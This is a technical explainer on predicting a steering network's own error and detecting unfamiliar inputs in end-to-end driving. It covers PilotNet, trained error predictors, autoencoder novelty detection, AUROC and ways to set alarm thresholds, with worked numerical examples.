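# Predicting a driving model's own steering error to detect unfamiliar inputs

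## Steering networks, their errors and unfamiliar inputs

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The conventional alternative is a chain of separate programs that detect objects, locate the vehicle, plan a path and control the car. When such a chain fails, engineers can usually trace the mistake to one program. An end-to-end model has few intermediate outputs to inspect, so its mistakes are hard to explain afterwards. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the main weaknesses of end-to-end models. Their mistakes are also hard to detect while the car is moving. One remedy is error prediction, in which a second network estimates the size of the first network's steering error on the current image, and an alarm sounds when the estimate passes a set value.

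The simplest end-to-end models output only steering. A steering regressor is a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image (regression means predicting a number rather than a category). Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built an early one, ALVINN, in 1989. It had only 30 hidden units and could follow a lane on public roads. Much of the research on error prediction uses PilotNet, a larger successor from the chip company NVIDIA.

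### From camera image to steering command

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the first version of PilotNet. The team recorded video and steering commands during about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, on a wide range of roads and in varied weather. Each training example pairs a single video frame with the driver's steering command at that moment. Training a network to copy an expert in this way is called imitation learning.

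A frame passes through nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image and record how strongly each patch matches them. The first three of these use five-by-five grids and move them two pixels at a time, which shrinks the image. The last two use three-by-three grids. Three fully connected layers then combine the results into one number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable weights. It was trained only on steering, without labelled road edges, yet its first two convolutional layers traced the outline of an unpaved road.

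The network's single output is 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. A right turn with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, a left turn with the same radius gives −0.02, and a straight road gives 0. For a given car, this value converts roughly into a steering angle, and later researchers who used the architecture usually describe the output as an angle.

Training adjusts the weights θ to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

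L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − aᵢ)²

xᵢ is a frame, aᵢ is the driver's command on that frame, f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output, and N is the number of examples. Because the error is squared, one ten-degree mistake counts as much as a hundred one-degree mistakes.

Human driving alone is poor training data because competent drivers seldom show how to recover from a mistake. The NVIDIA team therefore added images that simulate a car off-centre or at an angle to the road, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a test from before the training set was complete, in which a small wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it. The team suspected that the training images covered sideways shifts but not rotations. After they added rotated images, the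 robot stayed on the path.

By mid-2020 NVIDIA had replaced the single steering output with a trajectory, a line of points for the car to follow. One reason was that the same steering angle takes a car along different paths depending on the car's dynamics and the road's surface and sideways slope.

### Why the angle comes without a confidence

The last layer of a steering regressor computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layers before it, so the network returns a steering command for any image. No output value means "unknown", and even zero means straight ahead. When Bojarski and colleagues gave their 2016 network a picture of a forest with no road in it, the first two layers of features contained mostly noise. The final layer would turn that noise into a steering command, just as it does with the outline of a road. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving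 Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) makes the same point with a model trained only on highways and then given a dirt track.

Squared error also discards information about disagreement between drivers. The output that minimises it is the average of the commands that drivers gave on images of that kind. That average is straight on if all of them went straight on, but also if half turned left and half turned right at a junction.

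Treating steering as a classification problem does not provide a reliable measure of the network's uncertainty, which has to come from an additional procedure or a separate monitor. Michelmore and colleagues built a second network that divides the steering range into 200 intervals and assigns a probability to each, but they warn that these probabilities can be high even on inputs far from the training data. To estimate uncertainty, they ran each image through the network 128 times, switching off a random part of it each time, and measured how much the outputs varied.

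### The missing human angle

On a recorded drive, the true error is the difference between the regressor's steering angle and the human driver's on the same frame. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving model on recordings from Switzerland and reported a mean absolute error of 3.66 degrees. They measured it on held-out data, recorded drives not used in training, because a network's errors on its training examples are misleadingly small.

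While the model drives, no human is steering, so there is no human angle to subtract. The true error matters as much as before, but a monitor can only estimate it. Stocco and Calzana (2019) add in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that even if the best angle were known, it would be hard to decide in advance how large a deviation counts as wrong. The failure threshold, the size of true error that counts as a failure, is therefore a choice. Hecker and colleagues tried five, seven and ten degrees. The steering range matters too, because their degrees are those of a steering wheel that turns 720 degrees each way, whereas the simulator that Michelmore and colleagues used accepts only 25 degrees each way, so five degrees there is a tenth of the full range.

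Testing on recorded drives is called open-loop testing. The network outputs an angle, a computer notes the error, and the next frame is the one that the human driver's steering led to. In closed-loop testing the network's output moves the vehicle, real or simulated, and changes what the camera records next. The NVIDIA team's simulator did this with recorded video: it shifted each new frame to match the position to which the network's own steering would have brought the car, and counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. On the road, PilotNet steered for about 98 per cent of the time on a typical drive near the company's office, lane changes and turns from one road to another excluded. No error in degrees goes with that figure, because no human was steering along the path that the network took. (A simulator with an automated expert driver can supply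 a reference angle. A public road cannot.)

Tests on recorded drives and tests in simulation can give conflicting results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared two models with similar errors on recorded drives and found that one crashed in every simulated trial while the other completed most.

### Four quantities called "prediction error"

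"Prediction error" has several meanings in the literature. One is the true error just described, which exists only for frames that have a human steering angle.

The predicted error is the output of an error predictor, a second network trained to estimate the size of the true error from information available while driving. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) built one for PilotNet in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*. Like the true error, the predicted error is in degrees, and it is available immediately. But it can be wrong. For example, it might be one degree on a frame where the true error is nine.

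Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The error is the difference between the original and rebuilt images, commonly measured as the squared difference averaged over all pixels. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving should rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. Calculating the error requires no human steering angle, because the rebuilt image is compared only with the original. But the error measures differences in pixel brightness, which have no fixed relation to steering. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, object that the shape of clouds and the colour of shop signs affect the error, although neither should affect the steering. They also show that averaged squared error is a crude measure of similarity. Brightening a photograph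 and adding noise to it gave almost the same error, 90.6 and 91.7, but an index of visual structure gave the brightened copy 0.98 and the noisy one 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

The last of the four is the error of a forecast that can be checked later. A planner that forecasts where the car ahead will be in three seconds can measure its error three seconds later. One version of Stocco and Calzana's monitor does something similar. It forecasts the current frame from the preceding ones and compares the forecast with the actual frame as soon as the camera delivers it. A steering angle can't be checked this way, because later events don't show what a human driver would have done.

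### Unfamiliar inputs and hard inputs

An unfamiliar input, also called out-of-distribution or novel, is one unlike those on which the regressor was trained, regardless of what the regressor outputs for it. Chen and colleagues explicitly set out to detect images unlike the training set, rather than to determine whether the steering is correct. They note that a model may well be right on a kind of image it was never trained on. A novelty detector is a monitor that scores how unlike the training data an input is, without using the regressor's errors. An autoencoder can serve as one. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used novelty detection to make a robot fall back on a slower, safe way of navigating in new types of surroundings.

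Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, computed which parts of an image most influence PilotNet's output. In one frame, these included a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as they knew, had never appeared in the training data. This doesn't show that PilotNet steered correctly. Codevilla and colleagues provide stronger evidence from simulations in which they tested their models in a town and a kind of weather that were both absent from training. The best model in their detailed comparison completed 56 per cent of its trips there, where every image was new in both respects, against 92 per cent in the familiar town.

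Familiar inputs can also be hard. Hecker and colleagues found that their model failed most at intersections, in sharp corners, in congested traffic and among many pedestrians, all of which are common in recorded driving. Mohseni and colleagues found that their copy of PilotNet was also weak at intersections and in sharp turns. Both teams attributed the trouble at intersections at least partly to missing route information, because the camera does not show where the driver intends to go.

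Some unfamiliar inputs make a steering network drive worse, as NVIDIA found at a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. The team had tuned PilotNet on the demonstration course in rainy weather. The driving got worse when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course. Retraining on the spot with new recordings fixed both problems.

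### False alarms, misses and AUROC

Every monitor gives each frame a score and flags the frame if the score exceeds the alarm threshold. A false alarm is a flagged frame on which the true error is below the failure threshold. A miss is a failure that the monitor does not flag. Stocco and Calzana observe that a miss may end in a fatal crash, while a false alarm mainly annoys the driver.

The ten invented frames below are sorted by predicted error. The failure threshold is five degrees, so frames 1, 3 and 6 are failures.

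| Frame | Scene | Unfamiliar? | Predicted error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sharp bend | No | 9.0° | 12.0° |
| 2 | Odd vehicle beside a straight road | Yes | 7.5° | 2.0° |
| 3 | Intersection | No | 6.5° | 8.0° |
| 4 | Gentle bend | No | 5.0° | 3.0° |
| 5 | Wet road | No | 4.0° | 1.0° |
| 6 | New fencing along the lane | Yes | 3.0° | 9.0° |
| 7 | Residential street | No | 2.5° | 4.0° |
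| 8 | Highway | No | 2.0° | 1.0° |
| 9 | Highway | No | 1.5° | 2.0° |
| 10 | Highway | No | 1.0° | 0.5° |

With the alarm threshold at six degrees, the monitor flags frames 1, 2 and 3. Frames 1 and 3 are failures and frame 2 is a false alarm. The monitor misses a third failure, frame 6. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless frames that the monitor flags, here one of seven, or 14 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 degrees would catch frame 6 but also flag two more harmless frames, 4 and 5, raising the false alarm rate to 43 per cent.

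AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a monitor without fixing an alarm threshold. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so a perfect monitor reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The three failures (frames 1, 3 and 6) and seven non-failures make 21 pairs. Frame 1 scores higher than all seven non-failures, frame 3 higher than six and frame 6 higher than four, so the failure has the higher score in 17 of the 21 pairs and the AUROC is 0.81. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every predicted error would change the estimates in degrees but leave the AUROC the same.

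The result also depends on what the monitor is supposed to find. If the task is to detect unfamiliar frames instead of failures, the targets are frames 2 and 6. Pairing each target with each of the other eight frames gives 16 pairs. The same scores put 11 of them in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 0.69. At the six-degree alarm threshold, frame 2 changes from a false alarm to a correct detection, frames 1 and 3 become false alarms, and frame 6 remains a miss.

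## Training a second network to predict the steering error

An error predictor learns from the mistakes a steering regressor made on recorded drives. The recordings need no extra labelling, because every frame comes with the steering angle the human driver chose. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the steering regressor on a set of recorded drives.
2. Freeze its weights and run it on other recorded drives, which it did not see in training.
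3. On each frame, subtract the human driver's angle from the regressor's angle, and store the difference (the true error) with the frame.
4. Train the error predictor on the stored pairs, with the frame as its input and the error as the value to predict.
5. While driving, send every new frame to both networks. The regressor's output steers the car, and the error predictor's output goes to the alarm.

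Suppose the regressor outputs 4 degrees on a bend where the driver turned the wheel 12 degrees. Step 3 stores an error of −8 degrees. After training on many such bends, the error predictor should predict a large error on a new, similar bend.

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same procedure for predictive models in general. Projects differ in which recordings supply the errors, what form of the error the second network predicts, what input it receives, and whether it is a separate network.

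### Errors on training data are too small

A regressor might be wrong by one degree on average on its training frames and by four degrees on new drives. An error predictor trained on those same training frames would then output about one degree almost everywhere. Lahlou and colleagues warn against reusing the training frames for the same reason. Multiplying the outputs by four would not fix them, because the errors differ in pattern as well as size. For example, the regressor may have memorised a difficult junction from its training drives, so its error there is small, but still fail at similar junctions elsewhere.

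The simplest remedy is to hold back some drives from the driving model's training. Hecker and colleagues divided their recordings into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. The drawback is that each network trains on only a third of the data.

Cross-fitting makes fuller use of the recordings. With 50 drives, an engineer forms five groups of ten, trains a regressor on four groups and records its errors on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been left out once. Every frame then has an error from a regressor that did not train on it. A final regressor trains on all 50 drives and goes into the car. This takes six training runs instead of one. The stored errors come from regressors trained on a fifth less data than the final one, so they are probably a little larger than the final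 regressor's errors would be. Lahlou and colleagues use a similar scheme, drawing new random splits until they have enough errors.

For driving video, the groups should consist of whole drives, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a random split puts one frame in the training groups and the next in the group left out, the regressor has in effect been trained on both, and the recorded error is again too small. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, likewise keep all frames from one source together when they cross-fit a monitor for a network that draws lane maps.

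As another remedy, Mohseni and colleagues deliberately trained one copy of PilotNet only weakly and used it to produce examples for the error predictor. They reasoned that a highly accurate model makes too few mistakes for a second network to learn where they occur. A weak regressor makes plenty of mistakes, but some are in scenes that a fully trained network handles easily, and the error predictor will give false alarms there. Errors that persist after full training may also be hard to pick out among so many others.

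### Signed, absolute or squared error

The sign of the error in step 3 shows whether the regressor steered too far left or too far right. Engineers can train the second network to predict the signed error, its absolute value, its square, or a label that is 1 if the error reaches the failure threshold and 0 otherwise.

Take ten frames that look alike to the error predictor. On five of them the regressor's error is +1 degree, on four it is −1 degree, and on one it is −11 degrees. The failure threshold is five degrees, so one frame in ten is a failure. Trained with squared loss, the second network can do no better than output the average of its target over the ten frames:

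| Target | Best output for these frames |
|---|---|
| Signed error | −1° |
| Absolute error | 2° |
| Squared error | 13 square degrees (square root 3.6°) |
| Failure label | 0.1 |

The signed error is a poor basis for an alarm because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. At a junction where half the drivers turn 30 degrees left and half turn 30 degrees right, a regressor that goes straight has an average signed error of zero and an average absolute error of 30 degrees. If the average signed error is consistently nonzero, an engineer could subtract it from the regressor's output, so it is more useful for repairing the regressor than for monitoring it.

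The absolute error is the easiest to interpret because it is in degrees, like the failure threshold. The squared error gives more weight to rare large mistakes. In the example, the single 11-degree mistake contributes just over half of the average absolute error but 93 per cent of the average squared error. The failure label gives the share of such frames on which the regressor fails, which is close to what an alarm needs, but a 5.1-degree error and a 40-degree error get the same label. The label also ties the network to one failure threshold, so Hecker and colleagues had to train three failure predictors to cover three thresholds.

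The training target doesn't have to be based on the human driver's steering angle. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, from the Technical University of Munich, uses recorded disengagements, moments when a safety mechanism or a human took control from the self-driving system during a test drive. A disengagement is closer to a real failure than a steering deviation of a few degrees, but disengagements are rare, whereas every recorded frame has a steering error.

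### Why squared loss produces an average

The averages in the table follow from the way the second network trains. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the absolute errors on n frames that the network can't tell apart. It has to give all of them the same output, g. Its average squared loss on them is

(1/n) Σᵢ (g − eᵢ)² = (g − ē)² + (1/n) Σᵢ (eᵢ − ē)²

where ē is the average of the errors. The last term doesn't depend on g, so the loss is smallest when g = ē. In the example, nine absolute errors are 1 and one is 11. The loss is 9 for an output of 2, the average. It rises to 10 for an output of 1 and to 90 for an output of 11.

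A predicted error of two degrees therefore means that errors on frames like this one average two degrees, and some of them may be failures. The regressor's error on this particular frame may be different, as in the example, where none of the ten frames has an error of two degrees. The alarm threshold so need not equal the failure threshold, and in this example an alarm set at five degrees would miss the failure. Training with absolute loss instead of squared loss would make matters worse, because the best output would be the median error of one degree, which would not change if the 11-degree error grew to 50.

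The average also depends on the recordings containing similar frames. For an unfamiliar input there may be none, and the output is then an extrapolation.

If the target is the squared error, the average splits into two parts. Lahlou and colleagues write the expected squared error on an input x as

R(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

For steering, f(x) is the regressor's angle, μ(x) is the average angle drivers choose for that image, and σ²(x) is the variance of their angles. Drivers steer differently on the same image, so σ²(x) is irreducible error, which no model can remove. If drivers' angles have a standard deviation of three degrees and the regressor is four degrees from their average, the expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, whose square root is five degrees.

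Lahlou and colleagues want only the part of the expected error that more data or a better model could reduce, so they subtract an estimate of the rest. They suggest making that estimate from repeated outcomes for the same input, but driving recordings seldom provide these because each frame has only one driver's steering angle. When no estimate is available, they use the whole expected error as a pessimistic substitute for the reducible part, and a steering monitor has to do much the same. It will therefore give high scores to junctions where drivers steer differently, even if the regressor's angle there is as good as any network could produce from the image.

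### Image, features, saliency map or output

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) classifies loss predictors by what they receive. The simplest receive only the main model's output. Others also receive its input. The most informed also receive a representation of that input. This representation may be internal, meaning the main model computed it on the way to its output, or external, such as features from another model or a human expert's notes. The paper's theory concerns yes-or-no classification, but the same categories apply to steering.

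The regressor outputs only a steering angle, but that number carries some information about when the model fails. Mohseni's PilotNet was weak on sharp turns, so a monitor that simply raised an alarm at large steering angles would catch some of its failures. But such a monitor could not distinguish a well-marked bend from a badly marked one.

A second network that takes the camera image as input has all the information that the regressor received, but it must learn what matters in a road scene and how the regressor reacts to it. Giving it the regressor's internal features, the values that the regressor's layers compute, leaves it less to learn. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful second network could compute these features itself from the image, so the features help most when the second network is smaller than the first.

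External information, such as the planned route, cannot be computed from the image. Neither Hecker's nor Mohseni's driving model received the route. An error predictor that did receive it could predict an error when the route turned but the regressor steered straight on. But it would be better to give the route to the regressor too.

Advani and colleagues compared internal features with simpler inputs on VAD, a planner that outputs a trajectory instead of an angle. They counted a plan as a failure if its positions over the next three seconds averaged more than two metres from the human driver's. A small network that received 512 internal features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.868. Another that received only 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory reached 0.924. Combining the two sets gave 0.917, so adding the internal features brought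 no measurable improvement. The result depended on which simpler inputs the internal features were compared with. Under a slightly wider definition of failure that included collisions, the internal features scored 0.844, which was higher than the trajectory with the command (0.815) or the car's motion with the command (0.753), but lower than the trajectory, motion and command together (0.900).

A monitor can get a high AUROC without being good at spotting mistakes. In the same study, the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795 for one type of failure, a heading more than ten degrees off, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. All the monitors scored much better than chance over the whole test set, but close to chance within strongly curved trajectories. They had largely learned to tell turning from driving straight. An error predictor for a steering regressor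 can learn the same distinction, so its results should also be reported separately for bends and straight roads.

### A separate network or an extra head

The second network can be separate, with its own layers from the input onwards, or it can be a head, a small set of layers that take the regressor's internal features as input. A head needs much less computation, which matters little for a network as small as PilotNet but more for a large planner.

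*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) describes the best-known design of this kind. Active learning means choosing which unlabelled examples are worth paying people to label. Yoo and Kweon wanted to choose images on which a network was likely to have a high loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss can't be calculated without a label, so they trained a head to predict it. The head takes features from several layers of the main network, averages each feature map over the image, compresses the results and combines them into one number.

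They trained the head and the main network together. Squared error worked badly as the head's training objective, because the main network's losses shrank as it learned. The head mostly followed this general decline and did not learn which images were harder than others. Yoo and Kweon replaced squared error with a comparison between two images, i and j. If i has the higher true loss, the head's penalty is

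max(0, 1 − (l̂ᵢ − l̂ⱼ))

where l̂ᵢ and l̂ⱼ are its predicted losses. With predictions of 3.0 and 2.5 the order is right but the gap is only 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. With 3.6 and 2.5 there is no penalty. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) extended the idea from pairs to whole lists of examples.

After the last round of labelling, the head correctly ranked 91 per cent of pairs of test images by loss on a ten-category image classification task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was about 70 per cent for object detection and about 75 per cent for human pose estimation (locating the joints of a body). Pose estimation is the closest of the three to steering because its target is also numerical. On that task, the predicted and true losses had a correlation of 0.68, against 0.45 for an uncertainty score computed from the network's outputs.

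A head trained on comparisons gives a ranking without units, so an output of 3.6 doesn't mean 3.6 degrees. The ranking is still enough to choose images for labelling and to get a good AUROC. Squared error caused difficulty because both parts were trained at once. The five-step procedure freezes the regressor before recording its errors, so the targets don't change and squared loss is a reasonable choice.

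Joint training has two more disadvantages for a driving monitor. First, the head learns from losses on the main network's own training examples. These losses are smaller than those on new drives, which harms a ranking of inputs less than an estimate in degrees, provided the errors keep their order. Second, training the head changes the layers it shares with the main network. In their classification experiment, Yoo and Kweon allowed these changes for the first 120 of 200 passes through the data, then blocked them. An engineer who has already tested the main network would not want a monitor to alter it. Freezing the main network and then training the head on held-out drives avoids both problems.

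Gollakota and colleagues credit Yoo and Kweon with the first explicit study of loss prediction, but trace its roots to older work on active learning. The method has since spread well beyond active learning. For example, Segment Anything, a widely used model that outlines objects in images, has a head that estimates the quality of each outline. Hecker's team published a closely related method for driving a year before Yoo and Kweon's study.

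### A failure predictor trained on Swiss roads

Hecker and colleagues had about 150,000 short driving sequences, about 50,000 for each of their three data sets. Their driving model is larger than PilotNet. At each moment it receives four camera frames taken a quarter of a second apart, ending with the current one, along with recent speeds and steering angles. A 34-layer convolutional network, already trained to recognise objects in photographs, processes the frames. Three recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward, then handle the images, speeds and steering angles separately. The final layers combine the results and output a steering angle and a speed.

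The failure predictor has the same architecture, except that its final layers output one of two classes, safe or hazardous. A scene counts as hazardous if the driving model's steering or speed error reaches its threshold now or at any time in the next two seconds. The two-second window gives a driver time to take over. Because speed errors count, a scene can be hazardous even if the steering is perfect.

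The team tested the predictor on a hypothetical car that a human drives for a fixed share of the time. In one method, the human took over in the scenes with the highest predicted chance of failure. In the other, the human took over at regular intervals for the same share of the time. The table gives the reported gain in safety from using the predictor instead of regular intervals, for three definitions of failure.

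| Share driven by the human | 5° or 2 km/h | 7° or 3 km/h | 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

Hecker and colleagues give no formula for the gain, but their figures make sense if it compares the failures that remain. It can't be the increase in the number of failures avoided, because regular handovers for 40 per cent of the time should avoid about 40 per cent of failures, and 349.9 per cent more would mean avoiding 180 per cent of them. If the gain compares remaining failures, then with a human doing a quarter of the driving, regular handovers leave 75 of every 100 failures. The failure predictor leaves about 30 with the loosest definition and about 63 with the strictest.

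The team suggests that small errors are harder to predict because noise in the recorded steering and speed affects them more. A strict definition of failure also produces more failures, which may limit the share that can be removed. If half of all scenes were failures, handing over a tenth of the driving could remove at most a fifth of them, however good the predictor.

The predictor also did better than a method that hands control to a human when the driving model's outputs vary most under dropout, the random switching-off of network units that Michelmore's team used. Both methods could hand over the same share of the driving, so neither could gain an advantage by raising more alarms. The experiment shows that failures on familiar kinds of road follow a pattern that a second network can learn. But all three data sets came from the same collection of Swiss recordings, so the experiment does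 not test unfamiliar conditions.

### Saliency maps as the monitor's input

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each part of the input influenced a network's output. Mohseni and colleagues trained an error predictor on saliency maps instead of camera images. They had 54,000 frames from a single front camera, which they converted to greyscale, cropped and resized to 102 by 364 pixels. They did not add the shifted and rotated views that NVIDIA used to train the original PilotNet.

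The maps came from VisualBackProp, a method NVIDIA researchers designed with PilotNet in mind. It averages the feature maps of a convolutional layer into one small map, enlarges it to the size of the preceding layer's averaged map, and multiplies the two point by point. Repeating this back to the input produces a map whose bright areas are those the network responded to at every layer. On a clear road, these tend to be lane markings and road edges.

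The weakly trained PilotNet produced the saliency maps for training. The error predictor was a third network with the PilotNet architecture, and its target was PilotNet's steering angle minus the human driver's. The team could not get the predictor to start learning from random weights, possibly because saliency maps contain less information than the original images. So they copied the convolutional layers from the weak PilotNet and trained the predictor for 30 passes through the data.

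The main test measured the share of failures that the error predictor caught, with the failure threshold set at five degrees. A repeat of the test used an error predictor trained on camera images.

| Steering wheel angle | Caught from saliency maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The saliency maps made a large difference on gentle curves and none on the sharpest ones. They plausibly helped because a map removes details irrelevant to steering, such as the sky and the colour of buildings, which would make learning easier for a network with only 54,000 examples. The map also depends on the regressor, so it can show when the regressor missed lane edges that a person could easily see. The team suggests that the higher catch rates at large angles may simply reflect PilotNet's poor performance there.

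These figures don't establish that saliency maps make a better monitor, because Mohseni and colleagues report no false alarm rates. A monitor that flagged every frame would catch 100 per cent of failures. The network trained on saliency maps may have distinguished failures better on gentle curves, or it may have produced larger outputs overall and so flagged more harmless frames too. An AUROC for each steering range would have shown which explanation was right. The team also reports that the saliency version estimated the size of the error more accurately, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

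Mohseni and colleagues define the second network's target as a difference, which can be negative, but apply a five-degree failure threshold to its size, and they don't explain how they converted one to the other. If the network did learn signed errors, mistakes to the left and to the right would have partly cancelled in its output, and training it on the size of the error might have caught more failures. They also don't describe how they split the frames between training and testing. A random split would have put near-identical frames in both sets and made the results look better than they were.

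Mohseni and colleagues suggest that their results are better than Hecker's. The comparison is weak because Hecker's team used different recordings, counted speed errors as failures and limited the share of human driving. Mohseni and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and leave rain and fog to future work, so their experiment gives no evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

No one appears to have published a replication. Later work used the saliency maps and the error labels separately. ThirdEye, a monitor described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), also uses maps of what influenced the driving model. It scores them by their average brightness or by an autoencoder's reconstruction error and doesn't need a record of the driving model's mistakes.

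Supervised failure prediction has moved from steering angles to trajectories. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates the risk that a planned path will end in a collision and uses the estimate to trigger braking in simulation. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a small extra network to predict whether a serious failure will soon follow. The network's inputs are the frozen driving model's internal features for other road users, the car itself and the road layout.

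## Setting the alarm threshold from the distribution of errors

A monitor for a steering regressor involves two thresholds. The failure threshold applies to the true error, so engineers can use it only on recorded drives, and its value depends on how large a steering error is dangerous. The alarm threshold applies to the monitor's score while the car is moving. That score may be a reconstruction error, which isn't measured in degrees, so engineers usually set the alarm threshold near the top of the distribution of scores on known data.

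### The quantile rule

An engineer sets the threshold by running the monitor on recordings of ordinary driving and taking the 99th percentile of the scores, which is the value that 99 per cent of them do not exceed. On the road, the monitor flags every input that scores higher. If the recordings contain 50,000 frames, 500 of them score above the threshold.

The rule requires no examples of failures or unfamiliar inputs. This suits novelty detection, because nobody can record in advance everything a car might meet. But the rule sets only the share of ordinary inputs that the monitor flags. A monitor that produced random numbers would also flag 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, and it would catch only 1 per cent of failures.

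Richter and Roy applied the rule to reconstruction errors. Their model race car drove through hallways using a collision-avoidance network, and they trained an autoencoder on the same images. According to Chen and colleagues (2019), Richter and Roy classed an image as novel if its mean squared reconstruction error was above the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images. When an image was novel, the car fell back on its safe behaviour. In familiar types of surroundings, where it could rely on the network, it drove 50 per cent faster than the safe behaviour alone allowed.

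The exact percentile mattered little in such a simple setting. Chen and colleagues point out that when familiar and novel images look very different, their reconstruction errors hardly overlap, so many thresholds would separate them. They also report Richter and Roy's warning that the method would not work well on more varied images, such as those from real roads. The two sets of errors overlap on such images, so the choice of percentile affects how many novel images the monitor misses.

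Other projects chose different percentiles. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024) uses an autoencoder to detect anomalies in data from NASA's Curiosity rover. Its threshold is the 99.9th percentile of the training errors, chosen to limit how many samples people had to examine closely. *Anomaly Detection using Deep Reconstruction and Forecasting for Autonomous Systems* (2020) uses the 95th percentile, taken from a separate set of recordings reserved for this purpose. A separate set is safer because scores on training data tend to be too low, for the same reason that a regressor's training errors are too small. A threshold taken from training scores would therefore flag more than the intended share of new frames.

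The percentile can also come from a curve fitted to the scores. Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the reconstruction errors on their training images. If F(x) is the fitted probability of an error no larger than x, and ε is the acceptable false alarm rate, the alarm threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

In their example the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. A 5 per cent target puts the threshold at about 0.056 and a 1 per cent target at about 0.065. Fitting a curve allows extreme percentiles to be estimated from a modest number of scores, but the estimate depends on how well the curve fits the far tail, where there are few scores to check it against.

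A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most failures if its threshold is badly placed. Stocco and colleagues compared several monitors on simulated drives that included crashes and departures from the road. A variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution, had an AUROC of 0.924, and a monitor that forecast each frame from the preceding ones had an AUROC of 0.915. With the same target of 5 per cent false alarms, however, the autoencoder detected 77 per cent of the stretches leading up to a crash or departure, while the forecasting monitor detected 10 per cent. The forecasting monitor raised almost no false alarms in ordinary conditions, so its threshold was much higher than the target required.

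### Why the percentile must come from predicted errors

With an error predictor, the alarm threshold should be a percentile of the predicted errors, because those are the alarm's input. It is easy to use the 99th percentile of the true errors by mistake, since the training procedure produces a list of them, but predicted errors vary much less than true errors.

Suppose that 90 per cent of frames are easy, with a mean absolute error of one degree, and 10 per cent are hard, with a mean of four degrees. Within each group the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones increasingly rare. The share of frames with a true error above t degrees is

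P(error > t) = 0.9 e^(−t) + 0.1 e^(−t/4)

The 99th percentile of the true errors is about 9.2 degrees, so 1 per cent of them are larger. Nearly all of these come from hard frames.

A perfect error predictor, one that always outputs the correct average error for the kind of frame it receives, would output one degree on every easy frame and four on every hard frame. Its output would never exceed four degrees, so an alarm set at 9.2 degrees, or at the failure threshold of five, would never sound.

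| Alarm threshold | Where it comes from | Frames flagged | Failures caught (true error above 5°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2° | 99th percentile of true errors | 0% | 0% |
| 5° | The failure threshold | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5° | Midway between the two predicted errors | 10% | 83% |

The predicted errors vary less than the true errors because averaging removes the variation among frames that the predictor can't distinguish. The variance of the true errors here is 3.31 square degrees, of which 0.81 comes from differences between the easy and hard groups and 2.50 from variation within the groups. Only the differences between groups appear in the predicted errors, so their standard deviation is 0.9 degrees, about half that of the true errors.

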